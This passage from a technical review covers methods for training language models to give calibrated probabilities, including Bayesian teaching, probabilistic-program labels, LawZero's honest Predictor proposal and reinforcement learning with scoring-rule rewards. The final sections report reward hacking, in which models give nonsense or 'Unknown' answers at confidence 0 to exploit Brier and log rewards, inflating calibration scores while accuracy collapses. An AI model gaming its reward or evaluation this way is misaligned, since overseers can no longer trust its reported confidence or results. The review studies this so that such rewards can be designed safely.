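Wang and colleagues also compared their estimates with the average of the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI, using the same values for the three categories as Jiang and colleagues. The Spearman correlation was 0.903 on the 1,514 items from SNLI and 0.803 on the 1,599 items from another dataset, MultiNLI. On UNLI, whose sentences also come from SNLI, the model's correlation was only 0.81. Averages of 100 votes contain much less noise than UNLI's averages of two or three ratings, so much of the remaining disagreement on UNLI is probably due to noise in the labels.

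They report the same ranking risk, 0.1959, for the SNLI and MultiNLI items, which is probably a mistake. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the Spearman correlation of 0.803 on MultiNLI implies that about 19.6% of pairs are in the wrong order, while the correlation of 0.903 on SNLI implies about 13.6%. The risk on SNLI is therefore likely to be lower than reported.

The paper also shows three items on which the model's distribution over bins resembles the spread of human ratings, with several peaks where people disagree. One is the ambiguous proposition about Babe Ruth's 60 home runs. The resemblance is intriguing because the model wasn't trained on such spreads, but three examples can't show how often it happens.

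Wang and colleagues ran one test of calibration in the usual sense, using ProtoQA. For that dataset, described in *ProtoQA*, Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people each question and grouped the answers. When asked what people usually do before leaving home for work, 43 mentioned showering or cleaning, 30 mentioned breakfast, and the rest gave less common answers such as locking the door or praying. Wang and colleagues compared the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who gave it, and reported an ECE of only 0.0105.

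Low errors are easy to get when most shares are small. Suppose the other 27 answers to that question fall evenly into six groups, making the average share 12.5%. Someone who said 0.125 for every group would have an ECE of 0 and a mean squared error of 0.020. The model's mean squared error over the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues call its Brier score, was 0.0159. The exact baseline depends on how they grouped the answers, but without one, neither the model's ECE nor its Brier score is good evidence of calibration.

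### A smaller model from 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared their 3B model, CLUE, with the 2025 model on UNLI, using measures that depend on the size of the estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 3B | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 14B | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-VL, untrained | 32B | 0.075 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 32B | 0.106 | 0.133 |

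The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error, is 0.24 for CLUE, 0.27 for the 2025 model and 0.33 for Qwen3. Even CLUE's estimates are typically off by about a quarter of the scale, though noise in the labels accounts for some of that. A version of CLUE trained only on text had a root mean squared error of 0.22 (a mean squared error of 0.050), so training on sound and video as well made CLUE slightly worse at this task.

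The comparison may be unfair to the 2025 model, which learned UNLI's labels on the slider scale. If that scale is as steep as UNLI's smallest label implies, an output of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they converted the outputs. If they didn't, that would inflate the model's errors and could explain an ECE as high as 0.147. They don't report Spearman correlation, which would avoid the problem.

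The untrained Qwen3-VL had the same squared error as the 2025 model and the lowest ECE in the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low ECE partly to the model using only a few distinct numbers, which ECE doesn't penalize. Within a year, a general-purpose model had apparently matched a specialized one on squared error, unless the missing conversion explains the tie.

CLUE's results on sound and video are more mixed than Zhang and colleagues suggest. On yes-or-no questions about sound recordings, its accuracy was 95.8%, against 74.3% for the best untrained model, Gemma 4 12B, but CLUE had trained on other recordings from the same dataset. On video claims judged by the picture alone, their table shows that Qwen3-VL was right 81.1% of the time and CLUE 74.6%, which contradicts their statement that CLUE beats every baseline on the video claims. CLUE did have a lower squared error on the picture-only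 claims, 0.078 against 0.105. On claims judged by the sound, it had a lower squared error than the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (0.084 against 0.143) but a higher ECE (0.190 against 0.142).

Neither team tested the leading commercial models of 2026. The models that Wang and colleagues tested without further training date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues used open models with at most 32B parameters. The ProbCOPA results for GPT-5 and its contemporaries are for different items. A direct comparison would require giving a current model the UNLI, Circa and COPA items one at a time, letting it reason before it answers, and scoring its estimates and those of the trained models on the same probability scale.

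## Training toward probabilities that are known or can be computed

Usually, no one can check whether a label from a person or another language model is the right probability. But if a problem comes with an explicit probability model, a program can compute the right probability using Bayes' rule. The model specifies what might be true, how likely each possibility is before any observations, and how likely each observation would be under each possibility.

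Suppose half of a travel agent's customers care mainly about price and the other half mainly about time. Offered a cheap slow flight and an expensive fast one, the first kind choose the cheap flight 80% of the time and the second kind 30%. A new customer chooses the cheap flight. The probability that this customer cares mainly about price is now

$$P(\text{price}\mid\text{cheap})=\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3}=0.73$$

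Here 0.5 is the prior, 0.8 and 0.3 are the likelihoods, and 0.73 is the posterior. If the customer chooses the cheap flight again, 0.73 becomes the new prior and the posterior rises to 0.88. The probability that the third choice is also the cheap flight is then 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.74. A training example could use the first two choices as the context, "The customer will choose the cheap flight next" as the proposition and 0.74 as the label. The label is correct under these assumptions, but it may be wrong for real customers if the assumptions don't describe them.

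Older language models didn't update in this way. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on questions accompanied by various kinds of evidence. Irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71, though it should have left the probability unchanged. On math problems, evidence that conflicted with the correct solution raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The study measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the evidence, so not every shift is a mistake. The study also had no computed posterior to compare the model's confidence with.

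### Learning from a Bayesian assistant

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a larger version of the flight problem. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and is then told which one the user preferred. A hidden weight between −1 and 1 for each feature represents the user's taste. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without specific training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

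The Bayesian assistant is a program that keeps a probability for every possible weight and updates these probabilities after each choice. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models to copy the assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another set to give the user's true choice.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared these models, mainly the versions based on Gemma 2 9B. On conversations held out from training, the model that had learned from the assistant agreed with it 84% of the time. The model trained on true choices agreed with it 69% of the time, and the original model about a third of the time, no better than guessing. This measure favors the first model, which was trained to copy the assistant. But that model's probabilities for the three flights also followed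 the assistant's uncertainty more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30 for the model trained on true choices. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the flight the assistant ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the model trained on true choices.

A model learns better from a fallible assistant's recommendations than from the true labels. In the travel agent's example, the third choice is the cheap flight 74% of the time, and in the other 26% of cases the true label goes against the evidence. Those labels average 0.74, so a model trained with the log score on enough of them would learn the right probability. The assistant always recommends the cheap flight, so its recommendations are much less noisy and probably easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

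The drawback is that the label omits the 0.74, so a model that copied the assistant perfectly would recommend the cheap flight with probability 1. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models put more probability on their chosen flight than the assistant does, and had to sharpen the assistant's probabilities to make a fair comparison. Bayesian teaching is good evidence that models can learn to weigh observations, but labels of this kind don't teach calibrated probabilities.

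#### Beliefs inside the models

Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered the assistant's beliefs about the user from both trained models, but worked better on the model that had learned from the assistant.

To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers partly overwrote the internal state with the typical pattern for a different taste, such as a strong preference for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should, and stayed the same otherwise. Balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) was 0.77 for the model that had learned from the assistant and 0.52 for the model trained on true choices. Getting any effect required changing the internal state across 33 tokens and eight layers of the network, so the belief isn't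 stored in one place.

Finally, they put the beliefs recovered by the probes into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the assistant rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the first model, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the second, which was trained on true choices. The second model apparently had information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. Most of the first model's remaining error seems to come from its beliefs.

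Qiu and colleagues conclude that the skill generalizes to new domains. These were other recommendation tasks with a similar structure, where the model again has to infer a person's taste from a series of choices. The skill did transfer, but these tasks are very different from judging whether an accident made traffic worse than usual, where the context doesn't provide a clearly defined set of hypotheses.

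### Labels from probabilistic programs

A broader range of problems requires a broader range of probability models, and writing thousands of them by hand would be impractical. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write them. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built CLUE.)

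A probabilistic program makes random choices to simulate how a situation could arise. For a team sport, it might draw a strength for each player, draw an effort for each player in each match, and let the team with the higher total win. The simplest way to compute a posterior is to run the program many times and keep only the runs that match the observed results. If Jamal's team won its first two matches, Jamal's strengths in the remaining runs form the posterior for his strength.

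The language model wrote a scenario with several questions, listed the relevant unknowns, and then wrote the program. Running the programs gave answers to nearly 60,000 questions about almost 15,000 scenarios in sports, healthcare and general topics. Zhang and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and used the whole posterior as the label, with a target probability for each number token. This resembles training on probability bins, except that the bins are ordinary numbers the model already knows and the target's spread represents real uncertainty instead of being set by a fixed Gaussian. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

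The main test used scenarios with patterns of evidence absent from training, such as a player who wins consistently but loses one match. Training substantially lowered the average error, measured against the program's answers. A model trained only on sports also improved on healthcare, though training on all three domains helped more. In one example from the sports test, the untrained Llama put much of its probability on multiples of ten, while the trained model's distribution was closer to the program's posterior.

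Zhang and colleagues also edited one scenario in eight steps so that the evidence for Jamal's strength kept growing. Both versions of Llama raised their estimates. The untrained version's estimates leveled off toward the end, while the trained version's kept rising by one or two points a step, which matched the program more closely.

#### Whether the programs are right

The labels are exact given the program, but the program is a language model's guess about how the situation works. The program has to specify things that the scenario leaves out, such as how much a player's effort varies. If it sets that variation too low, a single loss will count too heavily against a strong player, even when the inference is exact.

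This makes one surprising result hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger error than the untrained Llama 3 8B, even though it is a far stronger model. Gemini may have reasoned badly, but it may also have made assumptions that were different from the programs' but just as sensible, which the test would count as errors. The trained models had thousands of examples from which to learn the programs' assumptions.

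Human judgments are a better check because the people hadn't seen the programs. On held-out sports scenarios, the R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) between the model's answers and people's average answers rose from 0.509 to 0.775 after training. Probabilistic programs from earlier work had reached 0.769. Training seems to have taught the model to match human judgments on sports questions about as well as the programs do.

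#### Transfer to other tests

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for Llama on five tests, with ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Test | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | ECE, untrained and scaled | ECE, trained and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0% | 61.2% | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
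| TruthfulQA | 42.2% | 43.2% | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 63.6% | 66.8% | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6% | 79.6% | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 54.5% | 58.1% | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.126 | 0.080 |

Training cut ECE by 40% to 67% on the five tests, even though none of them resembles the training scenarios. Temperature scaling alone did about as well, with a lower ECE than training on three of the five, so much of the benefit may simply be that the model's estimates became less extreme. But temperature scaling needs labeled examples from each test, while training on the program's labels does not. When both models were scaled, the trained one still had a better log score on all five tests, by 0.02 to 0.14, so training improved the estimates in a way that scaling could not.

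Training Llama to infer the strengths of players and the conditions of patients transferred poorly to flight recommendations. Its log score improved from 2.91 to 1.25, but a model that always gives each of the three options a probability of one third would do better, with a score of 1.10. Llama's accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%, so it had evidently not learned to infer a traveler's preferences.

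The gains on OpenEstimate, the test built from real datasets, also look smaller next to a simple baseline. Llama's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3, and its log score fell from 7.09 to 4.53. If the log score covers the whole numbers from 0 to 100, spreading the probability evenly over them would give 4.62. Most of Llama's improvement in log score would then come from no longer being confidently wrong. Qwen did better, with a log score of 3.86.

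Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of label. Training on only the mean of each posterior worked less well on nearly every measure. On MMLU, for example, it left Llama with an ECE of 0.216 instead of 0.112. They also ran the programs forward and used single simulated outcomes as labels, much like training on a traveler's true choices. This takes so little compute that it can produce hundreds of times as many examples, and in theory the outcomes average out to the right probabilities, but models trained on full posteriors were still more accurate and, after temperature scaling, better calibrated.

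### When a model can compute the answer itself

Current language models may not need special training if the prompt contains the probability model. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with ProteinWorld, a generator of fictional sciences. Each world has invented protein classes, attributes and experiments, connected by random probabilities, so a language model can't answer from memory. The language model starts from a fixed prior, chooses experiments, sees the results and reports its updated probabilities, which the researchers compare with the computed posterior.

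Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

This may help explain why Gemini did badly on the sports scenarios. In ProteinWorld the hard part is the calculation, which reasoning and code can handle, while a story about a tournament first requires deciding what to assume. Training on computed posteriors is still useful when a small model must answer in a single pass. For a strong model that can reason before answering, the harder problem is finding a good prior and good likelihoods, and it can learn those from computed labels only if the program that produced the labels used them.

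### Frequencies counted in populations

Some questions don't require an assumed prior because the frequencies are on record. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*, turned US census records into short descriptions of people and asked 17 models about outcomes such as having a high income. The estimates separated people with an outcome from those without it fairly well but were badly calibrated. Models without chat training were too uncertain, and chat-trained models were overconfident.

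Google Research's *Evaluating and enhancing probabilistic reasoning in language models* describes tests against a wider set of real distributions. The tests use financial data from the US census, climate data from weather records, and health data, such as step counts and hours of sleep, from 100,000 Fitbit users.

Later tests compare estimates directly with conditional frequencies, as in the diabetes questions from Plečko and colleagues and from the 2026 study of the health survey. But these frequencies have sampling error. At the health study's minimum of 100 respondents per group, an observed share of 0.30 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between a model's estimate and the observed share is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong.

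Adding conditions makes the groups smaller. If diabetes depends on four age groups, two levels of obesity and two levels of blood pressure, its table in a Bayesian network has 16 rows, and a small dataset may have only a few people in some of them. The 2025 work filled such tables with language models' estimates, using 80 published networks. The estimates were more accurate than random or uniform tables and were useful as priors where data was scarce.

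For example, suppose we treat a model's estimate of 0.30 as if it came from observing ten people. If the data contains five people in that row and three have diabetes, the combined estimate is (3 + 3) / 15 = 0.40, while the data alone would give 0.60. With 500 people in the row, the model's estimate would hardly change the result. Some published networks are standard textbook examples, though, so a model may have been trained on their tables during pretraining.

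All of these works used population frequencies to test models, but the same tables could also supply a very large number of training labels at little cost. A model trained on them might memorize the rates for one country and year, so a fair test would have to use surveys on other subjects or from other places.

### LawZero's proposal

In July 2026, LawZero published a proposal to apply the same idea to every statement that language can express. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a model, the Predictor, that takes a context $x$ and a proposition $y$ and approximates

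$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is a prior over causal models of the world, which are programs that describe how events cause other events. The prior might, for example, favor shorter programs. The paper sets out requirements and arguments but doesn't report a trained Predictor.

#### How claims enter the data

Ordinary pretraining treats all text alike, whether it is true, false or a joke. The Predictor's dataset would present direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements as facts, and everything else as a record of who said what, where and when. For example, it would include "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" only as something the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025, so the record would be true even though the claim is false.

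The truth of the claim becomes an unobserved variable that may help explain why someone made it. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and a careful source would publish it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Seeing it published raises its probability to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. If a second source repeats whatever the first one publishes, it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim is true, so the probability stays at 0.6. A model that only imitates text would become more likely to produce the claim each time it appeared.

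Considering every possible explanation would take far too long, so a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant statements. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. When the data includes someone's claim, one of the statements considered must be that the claim is true.

#### What training would minimize

Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. They don't give a complete loss function or a finished algorithm for converting raw text into records. This omission is the largest practical difference from training on probabilistic programs. Those programs are small enough to run, but nobody can compute the posterior over all causal models of the world and use it as a label.

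The training must also ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, and then play badly. To avoid creating such an incentive, developers couldn't reward a Predictor, or choose between two versions of it, based on what happened after deployment. They could use those outcomes only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later model.

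#### What is proved and what is assumed

The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from its stated definitions and requirements. One proposition is that unjustified confidence, such as an estimate above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, becomes vanishingly rare with enough training if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The paper assumes this convergence, and it also assumes that a statement written as a fact will mean the same thing to the Predictor as it does to people.

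The main safety theorem concerns Predictors that would cause a specified harm despite a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk too much. It says that

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their training loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

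The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, and the main question is whether $R$ and $C$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such errors. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, LawZero also says that the formal case depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

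The paper gives the example of a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But errors in a neural network are rarely independent, because all its answers depend on the same weights. A single mistaken generalization about how vulnerable people react could lower thousands of risk estimates at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that such failures could stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes. It therefore requires training to include enough safety questions that broad errors of this kind raise the loss.

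#### Objections to the accuracy argument

The most serious objection for probability estimation is that the Predictor's probability for "X is true" could end up measuring how readily people say X. Nearly all text about politics, history or everyday life would enter the training data as things people said, so the data would contain few confirmed facts on these subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact can explain many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each, so training should favor it. That seems plausible when the sources are independent, but a popular myth that spread from one source can explain many statements just as simply, and the Predictor would have to infer which sources copied others. Bengio and colleagues treat the question as something to test, for instance by checking whether estimates stay the same when statements are paraphrased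 or translated.

The posterior can also be wrong, because the data may be incomplete or the prior may be poor. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and call a Predictor honest if it reports what the prior and data imply. Their safety results measure harm by the posterior's own estimates. The theorems don't establish whether the data contains enough information to recognize a hazard.

Another objection is that a network might compute something internally that never appears in its answers. The proposed remedy is to make the Predictor reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, so that a misleading explanation would raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues say this solves only part of the problem, since some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

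Some sentences may be neither true nor false. "Torture is wrong" would be treated as a statement that someone made, which avoids taking a position on whether moral claims have truth values. But if moral claims do have truth values, the paper offers no guarantee that the Predictor would converge on the moral truth.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained language model on records in the new format could provide early evidence about accuracy and safety, although the real Predictor would not start from such a model. The experiment could test whether the model assigns low probability to statements that many people repeat but direct measurements contradict.

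## Reinforcement learning with scoring rules as rewards

The training methods described so far all need a target for the model's output, such as a label, a posterior or a recommendation, but reinforcement learning needs only a grade for the output. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, a program samples several responses to the same question, gives each a reward, and makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Whether this teaches a model to state good probabilities depends on the reward.

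Most of this research concerns a model's confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of a statement that someone else supplies. Some rewards that are safe for training a model to judge supplied statements fail badly when the model judges its own answers.

### Rewarding only correct answers

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.4 whether it states 40% or 100% confidence, so training does not favor the accurate number. The reward also encourages guessing, since "I don't know" earns 0 and a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average.

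Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They added irrelevant paragraphs and removed one or both relevant ones from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. After training, it answered 63% of the test questions correctly. When asked for its confidence, it had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have received by giving 100% confidence for every answer.

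### Adding a Brier term

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence $q$. With $a=1$ for a correct answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a-(q-a)^2$$

A correct answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.19 at 0.1. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.1. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

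$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when $q=p$, as with any proper scoring rule, and its value there is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The table compares models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. The separate classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The last column is the average over six other datasets, which include trivia, mathematics and science questions.

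| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by less than the ECE suggests. A model that always stated 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the drop in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 comes from no longer claiming certainty. On the other datasets, the ECE of 0.21 is still high, though about half that of the untrained model.

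On HotpotQA, the average answer-token probability from the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, but an ECE of 0.36. The token probabilities evidently still ranked the model's answers fairly well, so recalibration might have removed much of the calibration error without a new reward. On the other datasets, however, the AUROC of this average was only 0.60, against 0.68 for RLCR.

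Damani and colleagues tested whether the reward or the written analysis of uncertainty mattered more by telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis. Its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, so a developer who wants short responses can skip the analysis and keep most of that improvement.

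RLCR did less well in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it had the same ECE as the separate classifier (0.10) but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). It caught up when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, paired with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, but this fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

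### How a model can exploit a proper score

The bonus for a correct answer is essential. Suppose the reward were the negative Brier score alone, $-(q-a)^2$. A model with a 40% chance of being right that honestly reports 0.4 expects

$$-0.4\times0.6^2-0.6\times0.4^2=-0.24$$

If the model instead writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its answer is certainly wrong, so its confidence is exactly right and its reward is 0. Nonsense gets a higher reward even when the model is 95% likely to be right, because an honest answer would then get −0.0475 on average. With the bonus, an honest answer that is 40% likely to be right gets $0.4^2=0.16$ on average, while nonsense still gets 0.

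Adding the same bonus doesn't make the log score safe. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, reporting that confidence honestly gives an expected log penalty of 0.67 and a total of 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27. This is again worse than giving a nonsense answer with confidence near 0, which scores about 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus can prevent this problem for any bounded proper score. The log score is unbounded because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches 0.

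#### A test for safe rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, allow the bonus itself to depend on the confidence. A correct answer with confidence $c$ earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$. They call such a pair non-hackable if honest confidence always maximizes the expected reward and the reward for honesty never falls as the chance of being right rises. For smooth functions, they prove that a pair has both properties over the whole range from 0 to 1 exactly when

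$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}=h(c),\qquad h(c)\le 0,\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+)$$

where $0^+$ means a confidence approaching 0. If $h$ is negative everywhere, honest confidence is the only best report and a better chance of being right always pays more.

The first condition follows from setting the derivative of the expected reward, $p f'(c)+(1-p)g'(c)$, to zero at $c=p$. The second makes that point a maximum. For the third, the best expected reward is $p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$, and its derivative is $f(p)-g(p)$, the difference between the rewards for being right and being wrong at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this difference is smallest at the bottom of the range, so comparing $f$ and $g$ there is enough.

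For the RLCR reward, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-1, $f(c)=1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$. The derivatives are $2(1-c)$ and $-2c$, so both ratios equal −2. At a confidence of 0, both rewards are 0, so the third condition holds with equality. Under the plain Brier score, $f(0)=-1$ and $g(0)=0$, so the pair fails the third condition.

Doubling the weight of the Brier term, a reward called Brier-2, also removes the protection against giving up. The best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is then $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. At $p = 0.4$ it is −0.08, so a model does better by giving up, which gives a reward of 0. With the log score at full weight, giving up is better when $p$ is below about 0.65.

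#### The same rewards as a set of quizzes

The safe rewards also have a more intuitive description, based on a framework by Kalai and colleagues. It uses a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t=0.75$, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

Suppose the model enters every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence, so at a confidence of 0.6 it enters every quiz with a threshold below 0.6. If it states more confidence than it has, it can enter quizzes with a negative expected payoff, and if it states less, it can miss quizzes with a positive one. Tan and colleagues show that summing the payoffs gives a non-hackable pair under any nonnegative weighting of the thresholds that keeps the total finite. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $2(1-t)$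 gives Brier-1.

A developer may want the model to abstain when its chance $p$ of being right is below some threshold $t$. Tan and colleagues propose subtracting $f(t)$ from the reward for a correct answer and $g(t)$ from the reward for a wrong one, and they count abstaining as a wrong answer. With Brier-1 and a threshold of 0.3, the best expected reward for an attempt becomes $(p-0.3)^2$, which rises with $p$ above 0.3. But abstaining or giving a deliberately wrong answer, with a confidence of 0, earns 0.09, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.04. A model that learned this would abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 0.6, twice the intended threshold.

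### Testing the rewards on real models

Tan and colleagues trained small open models with thirteen different rewards. For Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, they used two mathematics datasets, HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two of the sources removed at random. Rewarding only the Brier score or only the log score reduced this model's accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. On the mathematics dataset BigMath, its accuracy was 0.01% and its ECE was 0.005 with either reward, compared with an accuracy of 67.4% when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

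The table gives the model's results on the modified HotpotQA. The last column, accuracy minus the Brier score, is the average Brier-1 reward.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Average Brier-1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 42.0% | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.551 | −0.128 |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | – | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Bonus and log score | 9.5% | 0.968 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
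| Brier-2 | 28.6% | 0.890 | 0.119 | 0.041 | 0.168 |
| Brier-1 | 41.7% | 0.747 | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.213 |

The models that exploited their rewards score better on AUROC, Brier score and ECE than the one that didn't, because the wrong answers they learned to give are easy to recognize by their confidence of 0. Evaluations of answer confidence therefore need to report accuracy as well, or use a measure that combines the two.

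Brier-2 lowered accuracy most on hard questions, where giving up should in theory be most rewarded. Compared with a reward for correct answers alone, it lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy ones. Some responses from the models that exploited their reward gave only "Unknown" as the answer, with a confidence of 0.

However, the theory doesn't predict whether a model will learn to exploit the reward during training. On DeepMath, a harder mathematics dataset, Brier-2 reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath it did no visible harm, even on the hardest third of the problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time and would have received more reward by giving up. Tan and colleagues leave the reason for future work. A developer who sees no harm from a flawed reward on one dataset can't assume that it is safe on another.

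A small enough weight makes the log score safe in practice. The models stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program mapped to values between 1/202 and 201/202. With the log term weighted at 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, giving up increases the reward only at confidences below that range. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the model trained only for correct answers.

#### What Brier-1 achieved

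Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, on the modified HotpotQA. On the whole test set, the model trained with the reward for correct answers alone had an ECE of 0.377 and an accuracy of 43.7%, while the model trained with Brier-1 had an ECE of 0.152 and an accuracy of 41.7%. The difference in ECE was larger on the hard questions, 0.489 against 0.193. On those, the model rewarded only for correct answers was right 21% of the time and had an average confidence of 70%. The Brier-1 model was right 19% of the time and had an average confidence of 38%, so it was much better calibrated, but its average confidence was still twice its accuracy.

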